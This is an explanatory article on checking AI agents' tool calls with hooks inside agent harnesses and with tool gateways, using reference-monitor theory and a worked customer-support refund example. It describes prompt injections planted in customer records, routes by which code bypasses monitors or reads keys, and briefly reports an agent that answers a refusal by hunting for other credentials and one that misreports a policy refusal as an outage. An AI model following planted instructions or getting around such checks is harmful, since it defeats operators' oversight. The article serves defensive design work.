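# Checking an AI agent's tool calls: monitors inside the agent's process and mediators outside it

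## Where a check on an agent's tool calls can sit

An AI agent is a language model that acts on the world through other software. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments. The program around the model, called the agent harness, runs the model in a loop, manages the session, carries out each tool call and feeds the result back into the model's input. Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, contains such a harness. Through its tools, an agent can query databases, send mail, make payments and run programs, usually without anyone approving each step.

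Organisations that deploy agents have rules about such actions, and some component has to check each action against them before it takes effect. That component can be part of the harness, a separate program between the harness and the tools, or the operating system that both run on. Security engineers faced much the same choice decades before language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

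### The reference monitor

The central term, "reference monitor", goes back to a study for the US Air Force. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a panel's advice on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel was mainly concerned about the "malicious user", somebody with a legitimate account who writes a program to subvert the operating system from within. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The term now covers any component that checks every security-relevant action before it happens and can refuse it.

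Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamperproof, since a user who can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it, a condition now known as complete mediation. Anderson argued that any program exempted from this check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements. The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly and that nothing bypasses it.

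The HIS 635, a Honeywell machine of the period, shows how a system can fail all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, a kind of reference monitoring. But most of the operating system, GCOS III, ran in a state that suspended this confinement, even while doing work on a user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem. Its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely, and Anderson considered the success of several penetration exercises sufficient evidence that it protected itself poorly.

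Designers of agent controls still measure their work against this list. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a proxy between the model's client and the tool server and claims all three properties for it: every call passes through one evaluation function, the policy runs in a separate process from the model, and each layer of rules is deterministic, so engineers can test it in isolation. The first claim holds only if the deployment leaves no other path to the tools, which the proxy's own code cannot ensure. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) is more explicit about this dependency and makes the operator responsible for complete mediation. To help, it supplies a program that scans source code for tool calls that skip the monitor. The scan mostly catches accidental bypasses, because it misses calls that the code assembles only at run time and calls inside third-party libraries.

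### Events, state and updates

In *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, Schneider, Morrisett and Harper specify a monitor in three parts. Security events are the operations that matter to the policy, so the monitor must mediate them. The security state is the information the monitor stores about earlier events in order to check later ones. Security updates are code that runs when an event occurs and changes the state, signals a violation or blocks the operation. They described this scheme for inlined reference monitors, whose checks a trusted tool merges into the monitored program's code, but it fits a monitor in any position.

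Suppose a customer-support agent has three tools, one each for looking up customer records, sending mail and issuing refunds. The company sets two rules. Once the agent has read a customer record, it may send mail only to company addresses. Its refunds may total at most $100 per session. Each call to one of the three tools is a security event. The security state records whether the agent has read a customer record and the dollars refunded so far, T, which starts at 0.

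```
                look up a record
  NOT READ  ------------------------->  READ

  mail to anyone: allow                 mail to company addresses: allow


mail to anyone else: refuse


another look-up: allow, stay in READ

  In either state, for a refund of A dollars:
    if A > 0 and T + A <= 100:  allow, and T becomes T + A
    otherwise:                  refuse, and T stays as it was
```

Suppose the agent looks up a record and refunds $60, so T is 60. The monitor then blocks a further refund of $50, which would bring the total to $110, but permits one of $40, which uses up the allowance. The condition A > 0 prevents a "refund" of minus $50 from lowering T and making room for more refunds. Under the mail rule, the state cannot return from READ to NOT READ before the session ends. The same message to a private address is therefore allowed before the look-up and forbidden after it, and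 a check that judges each call by itself cannot distinguish the two cases.

Rules of this shape are common. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Inline Reference Monitors*, show the same two-state machine for SASI, an early inlining system, with a policy that bars a program from sending to the network after reading a file. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for controls on agents, includes a sample policy that blocks mail to outside domains once the session has accessed personal data. A refund rule can also restrict the order of steps instead of the amount refunded. In a test scenario from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a router blocks the refund tool until the agent has gone through the ticket, contract-extension and service-credit steps.

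The mail rule deliberately checks only whether the agent has read a record, not whether the message contains anything from it. As Errico points out, a model can summarise or paraphrase what it has read, which makes the data hard to trace into a later message. The drawback is that the agent cannot mail even the customer after a look-up, so its answer has to reach them some other way.

### The path of a tool call

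A $60 refund passes through several pieces of software before any money moves.

1. The model produces text that names the refund tool, with an order number and the amount as arguments. Nothing has happened yet outside the model.
2. The harness reads the request. Before it dispatches the call it can run a hook, checking code that the operator has supplied for this point. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes the sequence in Claude Code: the harness compares the tool's name with a pattern, optionally tests a condition on the arguments, passes the call to the hook and reads back a decision. If the decision is to deny, the harness blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the hook returns nothing, the call goes on to the ordinary permission rules.
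3. The harness dispatches the call. The tool may be a function inside the harness, a program that the harness starts, or a tool server that it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that runs over HTTP or local pipes. A tool gateway, a separate process on the route to the tool servers, can check the request here and forward or refuse it.
4. The tool server contacts the payment provider. To open a network connection, as to open a file or start a program, a process has to make a system call to the operating system's kernel, and the kernel of the machine it runs on can refuse.
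5. The payment provider moves the money, and a confirmation travels back to the harness and into the model's input. Errico separates the two: the confirmation is the call's output and the payment its effect, and a control that waits for the output comes too late for the effect.

The tool server or the payment provider can also apply its own limits. Errico suggests this for companies whose agent is hosted by a vendor that gives them no hooks, though these limits protect only the tools the company runs itself.

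Many operators also write rules into the model's instructions, at an earlier point than any of these. A rule such as "never refund more than $100" may well reduce bad requests, but it cannot serve as a reference monitor. As *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains, the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it should control, so the data can override it.

Some actions skip part of the route, and a control can check only what passes through its own position. If the support agent also had a tool for running shell commands, it could write a script that sends mail directly. The hook would then receive a shell command instead of a mail request, a gateway in front of the mail server would receive nothing, and the kernel would handle an outgoing connection. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor at the host's input and output because a monitor at the point of dispatch receives only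 the actions that the agent declares. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts fifteen routes from a model's decision to its effect and eight arrangements of controls along them.

### Stopping an action and deciding about it

Descriptions of a check as "inside" or "outside" the harness often don't distinguish the enforcement point, where the action waits, proceeds or fails, from the decision point, where a program evaluates the policy. The two can be the same piece of code, or they can run on different machines.

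*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) presents the division between enforcement and decision as an algorithm. The enforcement point intercepts a call, and the decision point evaluates it against the policies and a stored state of budgets and history. The decision point can permit the call, deny it, ask for approval or change its arguments. If the call goes ahead, the enforcement point runs the tool, redacts the output where necessary and updates the state. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes these older terms from the zero-trust architecture of the US standards agency NIST, which puts the enforcement point between a user and a resource. For agents, the book puts it at the action instead, so an agent with lawful access to data can still be blocked from placing an order. It also adds "review" to the answers yes and no, which makes a human the decision point.

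Claude Code's harness does the blocking when a hook rejects a tool call, but the code that makes the decision can run in several places. A plugin can register a function that runs in the harness's own process. An operator can instead supply a script, which the harness starts as a separate process, or a web address, to which the harness posts the details of the call. Anthropic's documentation for its agent development kit describes a callback that receives the tool's name, the arguments and the session's identifier, and may consult other services before it answers. When a hook sends each call to a remote policy service, the harness enforces a decision made outside it.

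This arrangement lets the company keep the refund total and the rules on a server that the support agent cannot change. But the service receives only the calls that the hook forwards. If a program on the agent's machine issues a refund without going through the hook, the total does not change and the rules are not applied. Unlike a local function, the service can also fail to answer. By default, Claude Code lets the action continue when a web hook fails, unless the operator sets it to block.

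Other combinations are possible. In *Stop Means Stop*, the kernel blocks a tool process from every network address except the monitor's, so the process cannot reach the network without passing the monitor's checks. The monitor judges individual actions. For hosted agents, Errico proposes that the vendor call the customer's policy service before each tool runs. The customer writes the policy and makes the decisions, but has to trust the vendor to call the service every time and obey its answer.

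### What the monitor may face

How much any of this matters depends on what the monitor is up against, and there are three quite different cases.

The mildest case is a mistaken model. In an engineering article on the classifier that screens its agent's actions, Anthropic describes an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's code branch for its own. Errico describes an agent that starts by preparing for a meeting and, through a series of individually plausible steps, ends up in confidential strategy documents. Nobody is attacking, and the harmful call arrives by the normal route, where a hook can catch it. But a mistaken model does not always accept a refusal. Errico also describes an agent that responds to one by looking for other credentials instead of reporting the problem.

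In the second case, injected text misleads the model. A customer's message, or a note in the record the agent has just read, contains an instruction to mail the record to an outside address, and the model follows it. The attacker now picks the tools and arguments and can look for calls that the rules don't cover, but still acts through tool calls. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) points out that the harness runs hooks before every call, so if an injection persuades the model to request a refund, the request must still pass the check on refunds. A model that pursued a goal of its own would pose much the same problem for the monitor.

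Untrusted code beside the harness is a harder case. It may be a package the agent installed, a script the agent wrote, or a tool server the harness started on the same machine. Such code can open a connection without a tool call, and if it runs with the harness's own permissions, it may be able to edit the hook's settings or the stored refund total. This is close to the user Anderson had in mind, who can "execute arbitrary programs in order to seize control of a system". Errico's trust assumptions fit the first two cases better than this one. Errico treats the agent's framework as untrusted and the monitor as trusted, even where the monitor is a library inside that framework, but grants that malicious code could then call the tools directly.

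Which case applies depends largely on the tools. Anderson thought that even the insecure machines of 1972 could support a secure query system if trustworthy people built and maintained it, every reference to the database went through the check, and users could do nothing except submit queries. A monitor in ordinary software might be enough for such a system, but he expected the checks to need hardware support once users could write their own programs. The support agent with its three tools resembles the query system. If the company gives it a shell, an instruction hidden in a customer's message can become a running program, and the company then has the third problem as well as the second.

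## The case for checking inside the agent harness

The argument for putting a monitor inside the program it watches developed around 2000, when Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider at Cornell University built tools that inserted one automatically. A reference monitor normally has its own address space, a region of memory that the hardware reserves for one program, so the monitored program cannot overwrite it. Schneider and colleagues set out the argument in general terms and saw two drawbacks in this separation.

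Running the monitor in a separate address space slows the program down. Whenever the program reaches an event that the policy covers, the processor has to switch to the monitor and back, and the system has to copy data between the two address spaces. These switches were slow enough that system designers sometimes gave up the separation. Microsoft, for example, kept most of the Windows graphics code in the kernel's address space so that programs could call common drawing routines quickly.

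Separation also limits what a policy can cover, because a separate monitor runs only when something hands control to it. The kernel can enforce rules about system calls because each one hands control to it automatically, but it can't detect function calls inside an application. The Melissa and Love Bug viruses show why this matters. Each was a script inside an email message that the mail program ran when the user opened the message. The script had all of the user's privileges, so it could read the address book and mail copies of itself to the people listed there. The step worth blocking was the mail program's starting a script from a message, which didn't involve the kernel.

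Schneider and colleagues proposed the inlined reference monitor instead. Before the program runs, a tool called a rewriter adds checking code at every operation that the policy names. The check runs without switching to another address space. It can be placed at any operation in the program, including method calls as well as file accesses, and it can use the program's own data. In support, they argued that an interpreter, a program that carries out another program step by step, could perform every check that hardware or a kernel performs, and could also check the application's current and past states. The remaining concern was speed, and they expected compiler techniques to remove many checks that analysis could show to be unnecessary.

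The argument from speed is much weaker for an agent, because a model takes far longer to write a tool call than a computer takes to switch processes. The argument about what a policy can refer to applies almost unchanged. In one respect, an agent suits the design better than the programs of 2000 did, because a language model only returns text and cannot jump past a hook unless its tools let it change the harness. In those programs, the untrusted code ran alongside the check, so the rewriter had to stop the code from jumping past the check or overwriting the check's variables.

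### What a hook receives and what it can answer

Modern harnesses need no rewriter, since their developers have left a place for the check. The details differ from one harness to the next.

In Claude Code, the hook that runs before a tool call is called PreToolUse. Anthropic documents five kinds of handler for it: a script, a web address, a call to a tool on an MCP server, a question to a Claude model, and an experimental kind that starts another agent to investigate the call. A script, which Anthropic calls a command hook, receives a description of the pending call on its standard input, including the tool's name and arguments, identifiers for the session and the current user prompt, and the path of a file that holds the conversation. For file tools, the harness first turns relative paths into absolute ones, so the model cannot get around a rule about a file by writing its path differently.

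The hook can give one of four answers. "Allow" skips the usual permission prompt, although the operator's own deny and ask rules still apply. "Deny" blocks the call. "Ask" asks the user to decide. "Defer" ends the turn, so that an application running Claude Code in the background can collect an answer elsewhere and resume the same call later. The hook can also replace the call's arguments. When several hooks match a call, the harness runs them in parallel and applies the strictest answer. From strictest to least strict, the order is deny, defer, ask, allow. Schneider and colleagues had pointed out that several monitors in tandem enforce all of their policies at once, so an operator can split a complicated policy into separate checks.

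The callback in Anthropic's agent development kit runs in the application's own process and can return the same four answers. In one Anthropic example, the callback adds a sandbox directory to the front of every file path the agent tries to write to, then approves the altered call.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, lets developers attach a "tool guardrail" to a function tool. The library calls the guardrail before the tool runs and, according to OpenAI's *ToolInputGuardrailData*, gives it the agent, the run context and the tool call. The run context can hold whatever the developer has put there, such as the customer's account number. The guardrail can let the call through, give the model a message in place of a result, or stop the run. Developers can separately mark a tool as needing human approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a run pauses at such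 a tool and returns a state that the application can store, even for days, and resume once somebody has decided. The library also offers guardrails for whole agents, but these check only the first agent's input and the last agent's output. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

LangChain, an open-source agent framework, passes the pending tool call and the agent's current state, including the messages so far, to "middleware" that the developer supplies. The middleware either runs the tool or returns its own message instead.

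Strands is an open-source SDK from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. A Strands callback receives an event with the tool's name and arguments, and can cancel the call by writing a message into one of the event's fields. The sample code in AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* sends each text argument to a remote content filter and cancels the call if the filter flags it. A refund amount passed as a number would go through unchecked, so a company that copied this sample would still have to write its own refund rule.

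| Harness | What the check receives | What it can answer | Where it runs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, command hook | Tool name, arguments, session, prompt identifier, path to the conversation, sub-agent | Allow, deny, ask, defer, new arguments | Child process |
| Anthropic's agent kit, callback | Tool name, arguments, session, sub-agent | Allow, deny, ask, defer, new arguments | Application's process |
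| OpenAI Agents SDK, tool guardrail | Agent, run context, tool call | Allow, message instead of a result, stop the run | Application's process |
| LangChain, middleware | Tool call and agent state | Run the tool, or message instead of a result | Application's process |
| Strands, callback | Tool name and arguments | Let through, or cancel with a message | Application's process |

### The support agent's rules in a hook

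Suppose the company runs its support agent on Claude Code's harness, with the three tools on an MCP server named "support". As in the earlier example, the agent has looked up a record and refunded $60, and the model now requests another $50. The harness starts the hook and passes it a description that includes these fields:

```
{
  "session_id": "s-481",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "mcp__support__refund",
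  "tool_input": { "order": "A-1093", "amount": 50 }
}
```

The hook then works through the rule.

1. It uses the session identifier to find the stored security state, which is READ with T = 60.
2. It sees from the tool's name that the refund rule applies.
3. It takes A = 50 from the arguments. A is positive, but T + A is 110, which exceeds 100.
4. It leaves T at 60 and prints this answer:

```
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
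    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason":
      "Refunds may total $100 per session. $60 is paid, $40 is left."
  }
}
```

The model receives the reason and can offer the customer $40. If the request had been for $40, the hook would have raised T to 100 and printed nothing. The same hook can apply the mail rule, since look-ups and mail requests also pass through it.

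A command hook starts afresh for every call, so it has to keep T in a file or on a server. A callback in the application's process can keep T in an ordinary variable, which disappears when the process ends. Anthropic warns that the harness writes the conversation file with a delay, and that the file may lack the most recent messages when a hook runs. A hook that searched this file for earlier look-ups and refunds, instead of storing T, could therefore miss a recent look-up, and the mail rule would then let out a message it should have blocked.

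### What only the harness holds

Both rules so far depend on little beyond the calls themselves, so a gateway that could tell sessions apart could enforce them. The case for the harness is stronger for rules that depend on the rest of the session. Security Boulevard's *Why MCP Gateways are a Bad Idea (and What to Do Instead)*, an opinion piece, describes a gateway's usual view as "Call tool X with arguments Y from client Z". That view omits the user's prompt, the conversation and calls that don't go through the gateway.

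A check inside the harness can compare a tool call with the user's request. For example, a customer might write about order A-1093 while a note planted in their record tells the agent to refund order B-2210. A check that sees only the tool name and amount can't distinguish a $60 refund for B-2210 from one for A-1093. Claude Code has another hook that receives the user's prompt when they submit it. The company could use it to save the order numbers the customer wrote, and have the refund hook refuse any others. This rule is crude, since it would also refuse a refund to a customer who asked about "my last order" without giving a number, but it would block the B-2210 refund without having to recognise the note as an attack.

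A check inside the harness can also take into account which agent is making the call. Many harnesses let the main agent start sub-agents, which work on parts of the task with their own instructions. Anthropic states that hooks from the operator's settings also run inside sub-agents and receive fields that identify the sub-agent and its type. The company could let a billing sub-agent issue refunds and block refunds from one that only summarises records. The two requests might look identical to the payment provider.

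An argument's origin is harder to establish. None of the fields Anthropic lists for the hook records where an argument came from. For an MCP tool, one field gives the source of the server's definition, such as a plugin or the user's settings, but not the source of the order number. The harness assembled all the text the model read, but once the model has written "B-2210" into a request, nothing in the ordinary loop shows whether it copied the number from the customer's message or from the planted note. To track that, designers have to change how the harness gives the model its input.

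### Policies that follow the data

Three research designs from 2025 build on what the harness holds. They ask for progressively larger changes to it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to an ordinary hook. It provides a small language for rules about tool names and arguments, and a deterministic check applies them before each call. An operator can write the rules by hand, or a model can write them for one session from the user's request. For the customer above, the model might write a rule that permits refunds only for order A-1093. If the model writes the rules before it has read any tool results, the planted note cannot influence them. Progent also lets a model revise the rules during the task, which helps when nobody can know the right order number at the start. However, a model that reads tool results before revising the rules may be open to the same manipulation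 as the agent.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted and the other who may read it. When the harness combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are those whom both allow:

```
trusted(a + b)  =  trusted(a) and trusted(b)
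readers(a + b)  =  readers(a) ∩ readers(b)
```

The model's input gets a label in the same way. Suppose both the company's staff and the customer may read the customer's message, but only staff may read the record. After the agent looks up the record, only staff may read the input, and the input is no longer trusted if outsiders can write to the record. Everything the model then produces inherits these labels. One FIDES policy permits a consequential call only while the input is trusted. Another permits data to leave only if the recipient may read it, so the agent could no longer mail the customer.

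By itself, this would stop the support agent from refunding anything after its first look-up. FIDES therefore lets the harness keep a tool's result in a variable, outside the model's input, and give the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the task requires a fact from the contents, a separate model without tools can read them and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

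CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, replaces the usual loop altogether. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the support agent it might amount to this:

```
record = look_up(customer)
order  = extract("the order this complaint is about", record)
refund(order, 60)
```

The "extract" step goes to a second model, which reads the untrusted record but cannot call tools. A special interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and who may read it, and checks these labels against the policy before every tool call. The planted note in the record can still change the value of "order" to B-2210, but it cannot add a step that mails the record to an attacker, because the program was complete before the second model read the note. Since the label on "order" shows that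 the value came from the record, a policy can refuse refunds for order numbers that the customer did not supply. CaMeL copes badly with tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads, such as a request to do whatever an email asks for.

CaMeL's interpreter is close to the one Schneider and colleagues imagined, which checks the application's current and past states. This tracking has to begin inside the harness, which assembles the model's input. A gateway that receives "B-2210" gets only the string, without its labels. The harness could send the labels with the call, but the gateway would then have to trust the harness to label the data correctly.

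Schneider and colleagues show that a monitor watching a single execution cannot enforce a rule about information flow exactly. Whether information passes from x to y depends partly on what values y would take in other possible executions, which the monitor never observes. It can, however, enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the intended one but also forbids some harmless actions. FIDES does this when it treats the model's whole input as untrusted after one untrusted note, even if the note had no effect on the next call. The support agent's mail rule is even less precise, because it ignores what a message contains.

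### Refusals, bottlenecks and rollout

People who favour hooks make several further claims, mostly in articles by vendors and individual engineers.

*Secure Agents* bases its case for hooks inside the harness on what the agent learns when a call is refused. In its opening scenario, an employee called Alice asks an internal agent to cancel a supplier's contract. Cancellations above $10,000 need a manager's approval, and a policy server on the network refuses the call with the web status code 403. The agent mistakes this for a technical fault, tries three times and tells Alice that the procurement system isn't responding. She waits an hour and then files a ticket about an outage that never happened. The article argues that a hook could have returned the actual reason, and the model could then have asked for the approval.

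The point is plausible, but the article's own test only partly supports it. The test implements a policy with six conditions as hooks for two harnesses and runs six sample requests, five of which are refused. Two of the refusal messages include the rule that the request broke. The other three, including the one for the cancellation above $10,000, give no reason except that no rule permitted the request. Alice's agent would have learned that a policy had refused the call, which is better than a bare 403. It would not have learned that a manager could approve the call, because someone has to write that explanation whether the check runs inside the harness or outside it.

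Security Boulevard adds that hooks create no central bottleneck. If a gateway fails or is misconfigured, every agent behind it loses its tools, whereas a hook runs separately in each agent's process. This advantage depends on the hook deciding locally. *Secure Agents* does this by loading the policy engine into the agent's process once, so the decision needs no network. The AWS sample calls a remote service for every text argument, so it depends on the network much as a gateway does. A rule about all of a customer's refunds, across many agents, would also need some shared service to keep the total.

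The same opinion piece argues that gateways often collect the keys for the tools behind them, which gives attackers another place to steal keys. It adds that hooks need no keys because they only inspect the call. Hooks do work without keys, but the keys then stay on the agent's side, where a program the agent starts may be able to reach them.

The claim about deployment is the easiest of these to support. Security Boulevard describes deployment as turning on hooks in the framework and shipping a configuration with the agents, without changing network routes. In Claude Code, an administrator can define hooks in centrally managed settings, and Anthropic states that user and project settings cannot disable them. The administrator can also block most hooks from other sources. A company that runs a single harness could add the refund rule with one script and a few lines of configuration.

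### One integration per framework

The usual objection is that each harness needs its own integration. An MCP gateway can serve any harness that uses the protocol, but a hook for Claude Code does not work for an agent built on Strands. Arguments based on one company's single harness, like the one above, do not rebut this objection.

Part of the answer is to keep the policy separate from the code that connects it to the harness. *Secure Agents* uses the same rules file in both of its harnesses and gets identical verdicts on all six requests. The connecting code for one harness is about thirty lines. Six requests is a small test, and each hook still has to collect the user's role, the contract's status and the other facts the rules mention from its own surroundings. But the rules, which probably change more often than the connecting code, don't need a second version.

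A supplier can also write the connections once for everybody. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a tool that supports fourteen agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. In Python, a developer adds two lines, and AEGIS patches the model libraries it finds. When a model's response contains a tool call, the patched library holds it and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service, which allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a human reviewer. The service checks the call outside the agent's process, but that process still has to stop it, and the paper's threat model excludes calls that bypass the patched library. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, the service blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they had assembled and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six of them database queries that contained an "or". These results depend more on the service's 22 detection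 patterns than on its position, since a gateway that applied the same patterns to the same arguments would block and flag the same calls. One small team connected fourteen frameworks, which is the result relevant to the objection, but somebody still has to update the patches when those frameworks change.

Shared formats would reduce the work further, and there are signs of them. Microsoft's *Legacy Local hooks reference* for the code editor VS Code uses the same names as Claude Code for the hook, the decision, the reason and the replacement arguments. But VS Code shows the reason to the user, while Claude Code shows the reason for a denial to the model, so the script that told the model about the remaining $40 might not tell it in VS Code. Microsoft also plans to remove this harness in February 2027 and asks users to move to another. Pydantic warns in *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the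 documentation for a Python agent library with similar hooks, that the library's interface may change between minor releases.

Even within one framework, developers may have to add checks tool by tool. OpenAI's tool guardrails run only on the tools to which a developer has attached them, so a new refund tool has no check until someone adds one. Arcjet, which sells a competing control, notes that neither its product nor OpenAI's guardrails cover the tools that OpenAI hosts or task handoffs between agents. The objection matters little for a company with one harness and a short list of tools. It becomes serious when different teams choose their own frameworks, because the company then has to find every harness in use before it can know that the refund rule applies everywhere.

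## The case for a gateway between the agent and its tools

A company whose teams use several agent frameworks can move the refund rule out of the harnesses and into a tool gateway they share. Each harness connects to the gateway as it would to an ordinary MCP server, and the gateway passes permitted calls on to the servers that run the tools.

### How a gateway handles a call

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, includes a gateway of this kind. Suppose the support agent's three tools are behind it. The agent has looked up a record and refunded $60, and the model now requests another $50. The harness sends a message like this one, adapted from a sample in AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*:

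```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer <signed token for the caller>
x-amzn-bedrock-agentcore-policy-session-id: s-481

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "Support___refund",
              "arguments": { "order": "A-1093", "amount": 50 } } }
```

A gateway with the full set of functions then does the following.

1. It authenticates the caller. An identity provider has issued the signed token, and the gateway accepts it only from applications that the operator has approved. The token can also carry facts about the user, such as a role or a customer number. A plain header with the user's name would be much weaker, because, as AWS warns, it rests on the calling program's word.
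2. It looks up the session. AgentCore combines the session identifier with the caller's verified identity, so two callers who send the same identifier get separate histories.
3. It evaluates the policy on the tool's name, the arguments, the caller's identity and, if a rule needs them, the earlier calls in the session.
4. It forwards or refuses the call. If the policy permits the call, the gateway adds the credential that the tool requires and sends the request on. If not, the tool server receives nothing and the harness gets an error.
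5. It inspects the result before the agent receives it, for instance for planted instructions. By then the refund has gone through, so this step can only protect the model's later decisions.
6. It logs the call, the decision and the outcome.

The gateway can also leave the decision to another program. Baran (2026), in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, an article for the policy-engine vendor Cerbos, describes a gateway that sends each call to a separate engine and blocks the call with status code 403 if the engine denies it. The AuthZEN Authorization API, a standard from January 2026, defines a format for such requests. Under a draft extension for MCP, the request identifies the human user as the subject, includes the agent in the context, and gives the tool's name and arguments.

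Since July 2026, MCP requests also carry the tool's name in an HTTP header, as a sample from Google shows. A gateway can therefore tell that a call is for the refund tool without reading the message body. The amount is still in the body, so the gateway has to read the body to enforce the $100 limit.

### Reasons for a separate process

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the model can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits because nobody can trust its plan. That is a convincing argument against relying on rules written into a prompt. It is less convincing against a hook, which, like a gateway, is outside the model. AWS grants that checks in agent or tool code are "more robust" than prompts, but objects that they end up scattered across many programs, where they are hard to audit.

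A gateway is more secure than a hook when the agent can run programs that might edit the hook's settings or the stored refund total. If the company keeps the rules and the total on a gateway that runs elsewhere under a different account, such a program would have to break into the gateway to change them.

The other common reason is that one set of rules can serve every framework. Baran points out that a team using a gateway can replace its framework or add a second agent without implementing the limits again. Security staff can also change the rules without touching the agents' code, a benefit AWS claims for its product in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

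The rules still depend on the tools. If a developer renamed the refund tool's "amount" argument, the refund rule would no longer match anything. Baran recommends writing rules that refuse a call when a value is missing. The renaming would then block every refund until someone fixed the rule, instead of silently letting them all through.

### Who holds the keys

The strongest argument for a gateway concerns the tools' credentials. Suppose the company configures every harness to send its calls through the gateway, but leaves the payment provider's key in a settings file on the agent's machine. A script can read the key and call the provider directly, bypassing the refund rule. The provider will accept the call because the key is valid.

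Now suppose only the gateway has the key. The same script may still reach the provider's address, but the provider rejects requests without a key. The agent has only a token for the gateway, and any call it makes with that token must pass the refund rule. The limit holds even though the company hasn't restricted the network.

Who holds the key matters more than where the gateway sits on the network. A network rule covers only the machines it has been applied to, and a key that leaks in a log or an email works from any other machine. If the agent never has the key, it can't leak it. The drawback, as Security Boulevard pointed out, is that a gateway full of keys is a more attractive target.

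AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes how AgentCore keeps credentials. The operator registers each tool as a target with exactly one form of authentication. The gateway uses a role with limited permissions for a function that runs on AWS, and an API key or an OAuth token for an outside web service. A component called AgentCore Identity stores these keys and tokens and supplies them when needed.

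With a single shared key, the payment provider receives every refund from the same account and can't apply limits to individual employees. JFrog's *Propagating User Identity From AI Agents to Your Tools* describes an alternative in which each user logs in to the tool's own identity provider and consents, and AgentCore Identity stores a separate token for that user. Later calls reach the tool under that user's identity. Adding the user's name in a header instead works only if the tool trusts the header and nobody else can reach the tool to forge one.

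Keeping keys in the gateway gives no protection where a tool needs no key, as with local files, shell commands, and internal services that accept any request from inside the company's network. It also fails if a copy of the key remains on the agent's machine, perhaps from before the company had a gateway. To make any leftover copy useless, the company has to issue a new key to the gateway and cancel the old one.

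### Cedar rules in AgentCore

AWS made its policy feature for AgentCore generally available in March 2026. Operators write rules in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization, and attach them to a gateway. From then on the gateway refuses every call that no rule permits. A "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule, whatever their order. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes this refund rule, slightly shortened here:

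```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The user's name comes from the signed token, so the model can't invent it. But the model writes the amount, and the rule can only restrict which amounts it accepts.

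Cedar has no loops and no stored state, so a program can translate its rules into formulas and prove things about every possible request. AWS chose Cedar partly for this reason. The analysis can find a rule that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. It can also find a "forbid" rule that completely cancels a "permit" rule, and show that an edited rule permits more than the old version did.

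The analysis can't check whether a rule matches what its author wanted. In AWS's own example, the documentation states the requirement as refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule refuses a refund of exactly $500. The analysis wouldn't catch this mismatch because the rule contains no contradiction.

Trial runs may catch such mistakes. The gateway has a mode that records what the rules would decide without enforcing them. AWS Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, goes further. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and tool-call logs, and automated reasoning flags conflicts between the rules. Teams can then check which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked. People approve the rules, and Greenlight deploys them to the AgentCore gateway or to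 an open-source sandbox called Strands Box.

Because Cedar stores nothing, the same request always gets the same answer. A Cedar rule can limit a single refund to $100, but it would permit fifty refunds of $100 in a row. AWS released a second language, Dogwood, in the summer of 2026 to set limits on a whole session. Every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and Dogwood adds conditions on what the agent has already done.

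### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, is an open-source layer between an MCP client and its tool servers. Before the model receives a tool's description, the toolkit scans it for hidden instructions and for names that imitate those of other tools. It then checks every call against rules written in YAML or in the policy languages Cedar and Rego, and can allow the call, deny it or require approval. Finally, it inspects the tool's response. The toolkit also gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score between 0 and 1,000, which drops when the agent breaks a rule.

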